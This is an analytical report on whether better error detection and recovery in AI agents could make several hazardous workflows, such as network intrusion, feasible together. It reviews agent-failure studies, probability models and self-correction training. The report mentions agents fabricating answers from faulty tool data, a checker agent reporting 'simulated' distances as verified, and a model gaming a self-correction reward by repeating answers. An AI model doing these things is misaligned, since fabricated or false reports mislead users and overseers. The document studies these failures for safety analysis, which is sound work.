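# Error detection and recovery in AI agents, and whether it unlocks dangerous tasks

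## The argument that error recovery unlocks many dangerous tasks

An AI agent recovers from an error when it fixes its own mistake during a task, without outside help. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents have often failed long tasks because one step went wrong and they did not notice, misread the cause, or repeated the same action.

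Error recovery matters to AI safety because some long tasks are dangerous. A hazardous workflow, such as breaking into a company's computer network, is a series of dependent steps whose completion would cause or enable serious harm. If agents fail at such workflows mainly because they recover poorly from errors, progress in that one skill could enable them to complete several of these workflows at about the same time. People who watch for dangerous capabilities field by field would then get less warning than they expect.

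### How an agent works

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes agents as general-purpose AI models that use tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser to pursue goals. Developers call the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding".

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of mistakes by agents that operate websites and office software, formally defines the agent's working loop. A user gives the agent a goal, *g*. At each step the agent produces reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation, such as a screenshot or a program's output. The trace, τ, is the ordered record of these steps. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible next action given the goal and the trace so far, and the next action is drawn from this distribution, π(· | *g*, τ).

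An error at one step therefore carries over to later steps, because the trace that contains it is part of the input to later choices. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that early errors also spread through the environment, meaning the files, accounts and programs the agent works on, and may be hard for later actions to reverse. An error is irreversible when the agent cannot undo its effects within the attempt.

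### One mistake from start to finish

Duan and colleagues give a harmless example in which an agent is looking up a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle, there. At step 5 it recognises the problem, and at step 8 it reopens the Delta page and resumes the search.

The trace contains an error from step 3 onwards. An error is a wrong state of the task or of the agent's beliefs. Here both are wrong, since the cursor is in the wrong place and the agent proceeds as if it were in the right one. An error may or may not lead to failure, where the task ends without meeting its goal. This run would have failed if the agent had gone on to report flights from some other city.

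Detection is recognising that something has gone wrong, which the agent does at step 5 of this trace. Diagnosis is finding the cause. An agent that saw no flights and blamed the airline's website would have detected the error but misdiagnosed it. Repair is removing the error and its consequences, or reaching the goal by another route. The agent does this at step 8 by reopening the booking page. Recovery is the whole process.

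Recovery in this sense corrects only the immediate error. An agent that has got back to the booking page may still choose the wrong date ten steps later.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "fault" from the field of dependable computing. A fault is a possible cause of an error, just as an error is a possible cause of failure. In the flight search, the fault is choosing the wrong box. Faults can also lie outside the agent, such as a tool that stops responding or a web page that shows an old price.

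### Loud and quiet failures

Whether an agent can begin to recover from a failed step depends a good deal on how the failure appears to the agent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) distinguishes loud failures, which produce a clear sign such as an error message, from quiet failures, which return a wrong result that looks normal.

To compare loud and quiet failures, Kraishan placed a layer of software between six models and their tools and introduced one fault per run. In some runs, the fault was a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, each of which produced an explicit error. In others, the tool call succeeded but returned a false value of the right type and shape, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud failure and 58.8% of runs with a quiet one. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no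 introduced fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates how many false values they caught.

An agent may never try to recover from a failure it doesn't notice. In the experiments in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which used faulty files, databases and web services, agents fabricated answers when they accepted bad data on first contact, before any retry. If an agent then invents a figure instead of reporting that the data are unavailable, nobody has a reason to look for the gap, which a person or a later step could otherwise have dealt with.

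### The four premises

With these terms the argument can take the following form.

1. Hazardous workflows are long chains of dependent steps.
2. Unrecovered errors are the main reason agents fail at them.
3. Agents are getting better at recovery.
4. The skill carries over between domains, so that an agent which learns to recover in ordinary work also recovers better in hazardous work.

Therefore several hazardous workflows could become feasible close together in time.

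Under the first premise, a single error should matter a great deal because each step in a chain uses what earlier steps produced, and one wrong result can spoil everything after it. Bengio and colleagues present a typical cyberattack as such a chain, with stages from finding a target to carrying out the attacker's objectives.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which ranks unrecovered errors above other causes of agent failure, such as bad planning, losing track of information and lacking necessary knowledge. Evidence from ordinary work gives this premise some support. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and data analysis for biology. After its first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake.

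These figures show that unrecovered errors are common, but not that recovery would have been enough to complete the tasks. In the traces that Duan and colleagues examined, agents that recovered from every recorded error still completed only 60.0% of their tasks and failed the rest for some other reason.

Duan and colleagues offer evidence for the third premise by comparing two 2025 Anthropic models on the same desktop tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recovered from 64.4%. This is a large gain, but each model made its own errors, which may not have been equally hard to recover from.

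There is less evidence for the fourth premise. Duan and colleagues measured how often agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from a later one in the same run. They recovered in 76.0% of cases when the later error was of the same type, and in 47.5% when it was of a different type. This test covers only experience gained during one task, so it provides little evidence about skill that a model acquires in training. Some types of error may also be harder to recover from. Still, one would expect this pattern if recovery were partly a collection of remedies for particular types of error.

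*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that agents fail in qualitatively different ways in different domains, so no single definition of a long task fits them all. Rahman and colleagues observed such a difference. Software agents often didn't notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment returned rich feedback. Agents operating a computer noticed their errors but stayed stuck without such feedback. If feedback explains much of the difference, an agent's skill at recovery may not help it in a new domain where feedback is poor.

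The premises can fail separately, with different results. If the third is false, nothing changes. If the second is false for some workflow, better recovery won't make that workflow much easier. If only the fourth is false, hazards may still arrive, but one at a time, each with its own warning.

Even together, the four premises do not establish the conclusion. Two workflows may both depend on error recovery, but the second may also require physical work or scarce materials. The same improvement in recovery would then make the first feasible but remove only one of the obstacles to the second. For hazards to arrive close together, recovery has to be the last large obstacle to each of them, or the other obstacles have to be overcome at about the same time.

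### Where parts of the argument appear

The best-known statement of the second premise, or something near it, is in the *International AI Safety Report*, which was guided by more than 100 experts and has an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries. In the section on cyberattacks, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage sequences. Their examples of failures are executing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, and "failing to recover from simple errors without human intervention".

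The document makes the same point elsewhere about harmless work. Its executive summary lists recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things AI systems struggled with, along with counting the objects in an image. The section on current capabilities gives the example of a pop-up advertisement on a website, which could derail an entire task.

Bengio and colleagues also report that, in attacks that used AI, people set the strategy, divided the operation into manageable parts and intervened when the system met an error or produced unsafe output. Their interventions after errors supplied the recovery that the agent lacked, which fits the second premise well, but people also supplied the plan.

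So the passage supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. It gives recovery as one of three examples and does not rank them. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in attacks, similarly lists "error recovery and pivoting" alongside long-horizon planning and state management. The evidence for the sentence about simple errors is also old. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that go back to 2023, and the newest relevant ones date from 2025. The agents in those studies are much weaker than the ones in use at the end of 2026, so the sentence is better evidence of what used to stop agents than of what stops them now.

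### Persistence, retrying, planning and restarting

The second premise is hard to test if "recovery" means anything that helps an agent finish a task. Several other abilities and habits resemble recovery.

An agent can persist without recovering from an error. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. It did not recover because it never detected that it had asked the wrong person.

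Blind retrying means repeating a failed action without finding out why it failed. This is sometimes enough, as when a server is briefly busy. Kraishan found that after a fault, agents made at least three consecutive calls to one tool in up to 22.2% of runs, although they rarely repeated exactly the same call. An agent can reword a request without having diagnosed the fault. Wang and colleagues report that agents that detected a problem typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused it, so the same loop came back in another form.

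Retrying can also add an error. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that retries pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark, where simple retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated effects outside the agent in 53% of trials.

Planning, the choice of which steps to take and in what order, is harder to separate from recovery. An agent can plan badly even if it carries out each step correctly. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) attributes 55.8% of the problems in agents' software projects to planning, such as overlooking or misreading requirements before writing any code, and only 5.6% to an inability to solve a technical problem. These figures don't refute the second premise, because better recovery might still have saved a run that began with a planning error. For example, an agent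 that misread a requirement could have corrected its mistake by rereading the instructions halfway through.

*ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, also shows that error detection is hard to separate from planning. Most of the agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but they did worse when no error message prompted them to act. Ten agents completed all three steps of growing food, but none cooked more than one basic kind of meal. This could be described as poor planning or as an error the agents didn't notice.

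If every omission counts as an unrecovered error, the second premise is true of almost any failure and therefore uninformative. Rahman and colleagues offer a workable limit by counting a step as an error only if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had then, and leads away from every path that could still solve the task. Some runs fail without any single decisive mistake of this kind. These are failures of planning, memory or knowledge, and the second premise holds only if they are the minority.

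Restarting means beginning the whole task again. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) contrasts this with recovering before the attempt has finally failed. An agent that restarts can keep what it learned, but it loses its progress and needs a signal that the first attempt failed. The environment must also return to its starting point, because restarting the agent does not undo its earlier actions. Any messages it had sent would remain sent, and the account in the simulated company would still have had the wrong name.

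The system that Zhuang and colleagues built falls between restarting and repair. It saves the agent's context and its controlled environment together at intervals, so the agent can return to an earlier point and continue with information from the failed attempt. When agents in a study recover more often with such a system, the gain may come from the copies saved by the surrounding software rather than from a better model.

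### Hard cases for the definitions

Some errors disappear by luck. Suppose an agent enters the wrong travel date, but the page reloads and clears the form before the agent notices. This doesn't count as recovery for this argument, because there is no reason to expect newer models to be luckier.

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered whenever it solves the task after a first mistake, regardless of what fixed the mistake. They do not count a run in which the agent fixes its first mistake but then fails for another reason. Duan and colleagues check each error separately, using later observations to see whether it is gone. By that measure, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, while Rahman and colleagues found recovery in 30.5% of runs. Because the two studies measure different things, these figures can't be used to tell which agents were better.

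Duan and colleagues also found 172 recoveries, nearly a quarter of the total, in which the agent gave no sign of having recognised the error. In their example, an agent has already established which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between the two pages. Eventually it uses what it knows and selects the right product. Unlike the case of the form that cleared itself, the agent's own reasoning ended the error. Such recoveries without observable detection mean that detection, diagnosis and repair do not always appear in order. Other errors do no lasting damage. Agents that recovered from none of their recorded errors still completed 20.6% of their tasks.

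In the opposite case, an agent notices an error but doesn't correct it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using a language model to annotate each run under a written protocol. In 19 of them, an agent acknowledged evidence against what it was doing and carried on unchanged. One agent, whose job was to check results, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Better detection alone would not have rescued those 19 runs, but the sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way in general.

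When a block on access is deliberate, an agent acts correctly if it stops or asks someone with the authority to decide, rather than treating the block as a fault to repair.

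## How recovery changes the odds of finishing a long task

A simple probability model shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would then finish a 30-step task in about 4% of its attempts (0.9³⁰).

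*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to find how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. For a success rate of one half, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is about 7 steps when *p* is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 would hardly show on a one-step test, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

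### Adding detection and repair

Let *d* be the chance that the agent detects an error, and *r* the chance that it repairs an error it has detected. A step can now end well in two ways. Either the agent gets it right, or it gets it wrong and then detects and repairs the error. The chance that a step ends well is therefore

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*,

and the agent finishes the task with probability *s*ⁿ. With *p* at 0.9, the results are as follows.

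| Share of errors recovered (*dr*) | Success per step (*s*) | Success over 30 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 4% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 21% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 74% | 69 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 97% | 693 |

Improving detection alone has a limited effect, because the share of errors an agent recovers from is the share it detects (*d*) times the share of those it repairs (*r*). An agent that detects 90% of its errors but repairs only half of those recovers from 45% of all its errors and finishes 18% of its 30-step tasks. Perfect detection would raise the completion rate only to 21%. To reach 74%, the agent would have to detect about 95% of its errors and repair about 95% of those.

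Agents recovered from 52% of errors in the traces that Duan and colleagues examined, which gives a rough real-world value for *dr*. With that value, the success rate in the 30-step example would be 23%. In the formula, however, every unrecovered error is fatal, while some errors in those traces did no lasting damage. *p* should therefore count only errors that would ruin the task if left uncorrected.

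A rising success rate is weak evidence of better recovery, because under the same formula, making fewer mistakes also raises it. An agent that makes mistakes at 1% of steps and never recovers finishes 74% of 30-step tasks, the same share as an agent that makes mistakes at 10% of steps and recovers from 90% of them.

### Why progress can look sudden

When *p* is 0.9, the agent makes three errors on average over 30 steps, and it usually fails unless it recovers from all of them. Raising *dr* from 0 to 0.5 adds only 17 percentage points to its success rate, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 53.

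The effect is stronger for longer tasks. Over 300 steps, the agent succeeds about 5% of the time when *dr* is 0.9 and 74% of the time when it is 0.99. Even if recovery improved steadily, someone who recorded only whether agents finished the task would see almost no progress while recovery rose from zero to 90%, and then a steep rise.

This supports the idea that a hazardous workflow could become feasible with little warning, but gives less support to the idea that several would do so together. With the same *p*, an agent reaches a 50% success rate on a 15-step task when *dr* is 0.55, on a 30-step task when it is 0.77, and on a 60-step task when it is 0.89. The time between these points depends on how fast recovery improves. Workflows also differ in how often agents make mistakes and how easily agents can detect and repair them, which would spread the dates further apart.

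### Errors that cannot be undone

If a share *u* of errors is irreversible, the agent can recover only from the rest, and the chance that a step ends well becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)*dr*. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and a fifth of errors are irreversible. Even an agent that recovers from every other error has a 98% chance of getting through each step, and finishes 55% of its 30-step tasks. If half of errors are irreversible, it finishes 21%.

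Further gains in recovery increase the chance of success less near the ceiling. Raising the recovery rate for reversible errors from 90% to 100% increases the chance of success from 43% to 55% if a fifth of all errors are irreversible, and from 74% to 100% if none are. To go beyond the ceiling, the agent must make fewer irreversible errors, for example by checking its work before an action it cannot undo.

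### LeCun's argument that errors compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the formula for a chain without recovery to argue that today's language models cannot be reliable over long outputs. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with length. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

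Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never corrects an error. Under these assumptions, a 1% error rate would reduce the chance of a fully correct answer to one half after about 70 tokens. LeCun acknowledges that independence is "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expects errors to persist because developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but possible prompts vastly outnumber those that training can cover.

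The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster at a few key tokens, while grammar and context largely determine the others. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the model almost never gets the others wrong. The answer is then correct 82% of the time. With a 1% error rate at every token, it would be correct less than 0.01% of the time.

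LeCun's argument assumes that errors are permanent, and the usual reply is that models correct themselves. This reply is right, but how much correction helps depends on the form it takes. In the formula above, the agent gets one chance to recover from each error, so its success rate, *s*ⁿ, still falls exponentially with task length, though more slowly.

Miranda suggests a model in which correction makes a larger difference. The agent moves between being on track and off track, and at every step off track it has some chance of getting back. If it goes off track with probability 0.1 per step and returns with probability 0.5, in the long run it is on track 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or 83%, of the time. The chance of being on track is about the same after 30 steps as after 3,000, so if a task only requires the agent to be on track at the end, its length stops affecting the odds of success. Miranda proposes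 testing whether this model fits real systems better than LeCun's, but reports no results. Irreversible errors would bring back the exponential decline, because the agent could never recover from them.

Error rates can also become very small. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, that would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. LeCun's formula still holds under its assumptions, but we can't use it to derive a practical limit without knowing the error rate and how often the system recovers.

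### Ord's half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and compared the results with how long people take. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

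If an agent's half-life is *T*, it completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*T*). Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing one day's work has a 25% chance of doing two days' work. An agent completes tasks a third as long as its half-life about 80% of the time, and tasks a seventieth as long about 99% of the time.

The constant failure rate model fits METR's data fairly well, but not perfectly. It predicts that tasks agents complete 80% of the time will be about three times shorter than tasks they complete half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that they are four to six times shorter.

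The exponential decline in success doesn't show how many errors an agent recovered from. By the chain formula, an agent that recovers from 90% of its errors still has a constant failure rate per step, so its success rate still declines exponentially with task length. Ord took the constant rate as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but this inference is weak because agents that recover well can show the same pattern.

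*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different account of the same data. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, as if the agent were a chess player and the task its opponent. On this view, agents fail at long tasks because those tasks are harder, not because more steps give them more chances to make a mistake. This account explains the data about as well as Ord's model does.

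Human success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier failures. If so, agents would gain a lot from better recovery.

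Ord also gives a more mundane explanation, that the human data combine people of different ability. Suppose each person has a constant failure rate, but half of them complete 80% of one-hour tasks and the other half complete 20%. Together they complete 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, the groups complete 64% and 4%, an average of 34% instead of the 25% that a single constant rate would give. The combined curve therefore flattens even if nobody recovers from errors.

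In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A newer analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, *k*. A value of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means the rate declines as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute, and that this effect is stronger for people.

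But differences between tasks can flatten the curve, just as differences between people can. Zhao (2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*) simulated agents whose failure rate stayed constant during each task, on tasks of varying difficulty, and the fitted shape parameter was 0.53. An estimate of 0.6 therefore doesn't show that the failure rate falls during a task.

Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate these effects. If an agent always passes some one-hour tasks and always fails others, differences between tasks must explain much of the curve. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate declined. In the earlier of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the later release, nine of the ten strongest models showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks for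 which METR had timed people.

A rising rate could mean that errors accumulate, or that long tasks are harder for agents than their human working time suggests. Zhao notes that researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart. Until they do, METR's curves are poor evidence about how well agents recover from errors, or whether people recover better.

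### When earlier mistakes make new ones likelier

The chain formula treats errors as independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

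To find out whether mistakes cause further mistakes, Sinha and colleagues put false answers into the record of earlier turns. They scored each addition separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not count as a new error. The more false answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but they were no better at handling errors in the record. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, yet still got worse as errors were added. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many mistakes that is another mistake.

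The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues observed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Reasoning does not always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% with one wrong solution and fell to 95% with two. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, their new answers still resembled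 the wrong one in structure.

An agent repairing its own error is in a situation more like the one Cheng and colleagues tested, because it has to examine its failed attempt to work out what went wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026), which covers ten models, likewise reports that the more failures a model has in its context, the more likely it is to repeat them. Training on examples with added errors made models more robust to bad context but did not always make them better at correcting themselves over several turns.

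These findings matter only for agents that recover from errors. Without recovery, the first error ends the attempt, so the agent never works with an error in its context. An agent that recovers continues with the repaired error still in its context. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% error rate per step and recovers from 90% of its errors. Its success rate over 30 steps is 74% if the error rate stays constant, but 61% if the error rate doubles after the first error.

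The damage could also build up with every error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula in which the error rate at step *t* is *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1), where *q* is the error rate with a clean context and *c* sets how fast the rate grows. With *q* at 1% and *c* at 0.05, the error rate passes 4% by step 30. Nobody has fitted these values to data, and the formula cannot hold for very long tasks because it would give probabilities above one.

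Agents in Duan and colleagues' study did better on a later error when they had already recovered from one of the same type. When past errors instead make later ones more likely, software around the model can delete failed attempts from its context. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced this effect in their test, but the agent may also lose what it learned from the failed attempts.

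### A proposed law of recoverability

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula for how well agents recover when their tools fail. They define an efficiency score, ES, as the agent's success rate after failures, reduced according to how much text it had to process. "Regret" is how much worse the agent does than the best possible recovery method, counting both unresolved failures and cost, with later steps weighted less. With the weights they chose, the law is

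predicted regret = 10 × (1 − ES).

They tested it on four sets of tool-use tasks, with four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and several recovery methods. Predictions came within 5% of the observed values. A model with no added recovery method had an ES of 0.312, which gives a predicted regret of 6.88, and the observed regret was 7.17. For the best method, the predicted regret was 1.86 and the observed regret was 1.87.

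The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sides of the equation are calculated from the same runs. An agent that resolves more failures with fewer resources will have a higher ES and a lower regret almost by definition. The argument about hazardous workflows would need a way to predict how often an agent will recover, based on how often it errs, detects errors and repairs them, and the law cannot provide that.

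The reported regret figures are also inconsistent with the paper's definition of regret. Since nobody knows the best possible method, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu compare each method with the best one they tested. That method must have a regret of zero, but the lowest figure they report is 1.87. The figures would make more sense if they measured the distance from an agent that never fails.

The paper predicts that the law will break down when a tool changes its behaviour without notice, when retries use almost no resources, or when a recovery leaves lasting traces in the agent's memory or context. The last condition will often arise in long tasks. The paper's data also cast doubt on a constant *dr*. The best method's recovery score, which penalises extra tool calls, fell from 86% at the second step to 59.5% at the sixth.

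## Whether models correct mistakes in their own reasoning

The recovery formula needs values for *d*, the chance that an agent detects an error, and *r*, the chance that it then repairs it. Both depend on the information the agent has. A mistake in the agent's own reasoning is often a quiet failure, so the agent may have to find it by checking its work.

In self-correction, a model revises its own answer or reasoning. Researchers call it "intrinsic" when the model has no outside feedback, such as a test result, a tool's output or a critic's comments. Models have corrected themselves much better with reliable feedback than without it, so a study that mixes the two conditions can make them look better at finding their own mistakes than they are.

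### Early tests without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction, which means correction without outside feedback, in the models of that year. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The open model Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Rewording the request for a review did not raise accuracy above its starting level.

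Earlier studies reported improvements, but their experimenters used the correct answers to stop the model from revising its answer once it was right. With this rule, GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but without it the score fell to 41.8% after two rounds. The rule would help even a model that guesses, because the model revises only wrong answers and so can't lose any right ones.

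The recovery formula leaves out the risk of spoiling correct work. Let *f* be the chance that a model wrongly changes something it had right. After a review, the chance of being right is

*s* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*dr*.

Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right, and reviewing every step lets it recover from half of its errors. The review helps only if it spoils fewer than 5.6% of the correct steps. If the agent gets 99% of its steps right, the limit is 0.5%. A more accurate agent therefore needs a much lower rate of false alarms for review to help.

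GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the maths problems. The answers it changed went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Debate between copies of GPT-3.5 was also less accurate than a majority vote among independent answers. With nine responses each, debate got 83.0% of the problems right and voting got 88.2%.

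*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produced self-correction in general tasks, except those whose answers divide into parts that a model can check separately. Self-correction worked when a model had reliable feedback, for example from a program that ran its code, or when developers had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a large set of suitable examples. According to the survey, the bottleneck was producing the feedback, which suggests that *d* was a bigger problem than *r*.

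These negative results concern models that had little or no training in checking their work. Developers have since changed that.

### How training can teach a model to check its work

The obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it on examples of wrong answers followed by corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and accuracy rose by at most 1.8 percentage points between the first and second answers. They found two reasons for the small gain. The examples contained mistakes the model made before training, but after training it made different ones. The model also learned to leave its second answer almost unchanged.

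In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The model therefore practises on its current mistakes, which deals with the first problem. The second problem remains, because a model rewarded for a correct second answer can learn either to fix a wrong first answer or to get the first answer right and repeat it. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the model learned the latter.

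Their method, SCoRe, adds two measures against this:

1. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for correct second answers, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can then do better only by revising well.
2. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁). Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct first or second answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer earns *α*, spoiling a right one costs *α*, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

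The next table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming. The spoiled column gives the share of initially right answers that became wrong, and the fixed column gives the share of initially wrong answers that became right. Both are calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled (*f*) | Wrong answers fixed (*dr*) | Right after review |
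|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before SCoRe | 52.6% | 30% | 10% | 41.4% |
| Maths, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 2% | 15% | 64.4% |
| Programming, before SCoRe | 53.7% | 9% | 17% | 56.7% |
| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 6% | 32% | 64.6% |

In maths, reviewing answers lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. In programming, by contrast, most of the improvement came from fixing errors. Even so, the trained models left about two-thirds of their wrong programs and six-sevenths of their wrong maths answers uncorrected.

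Training the model to solve problems better did not teach it to correct its own mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues trained it only to get its first answer right, it scored 61.8% in maths, but its score fell to 59.4% after it reviewed its answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a simpler reward to train a model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes 16 responses, each with its working followed by an answer. A program sets the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running code against tests, and by checking that the layout is correct. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, with the result divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and all the layouts are correct, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes responses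 with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward depends only on the final answer. A response that makes a mistake, goes back and ends with the right answer therefore gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, and more than one that never goes back and ends with the wrong answer. If backtracking leads to more right answers, training will encourage it, even though nobody has shown the model how to do it.

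During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a US school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. Partway through, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reflecting on its work. This shows that a habit of checking can appear abruptly within a single training run, but we can't tell from a word count how many mistakes the model fixed. R1-Zero might mostly have learned to solve problems correctly the first time, as the model in Kumar and colleagues' experiments did.

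### Whether visible reflection changes answers

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined self-correction in eight reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It used a separate language model to find every candidate answer in the working, then compared each candidate with the next. In over 90% of these pairs, the reasoning model confirmed its previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of pairs went from a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the working but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

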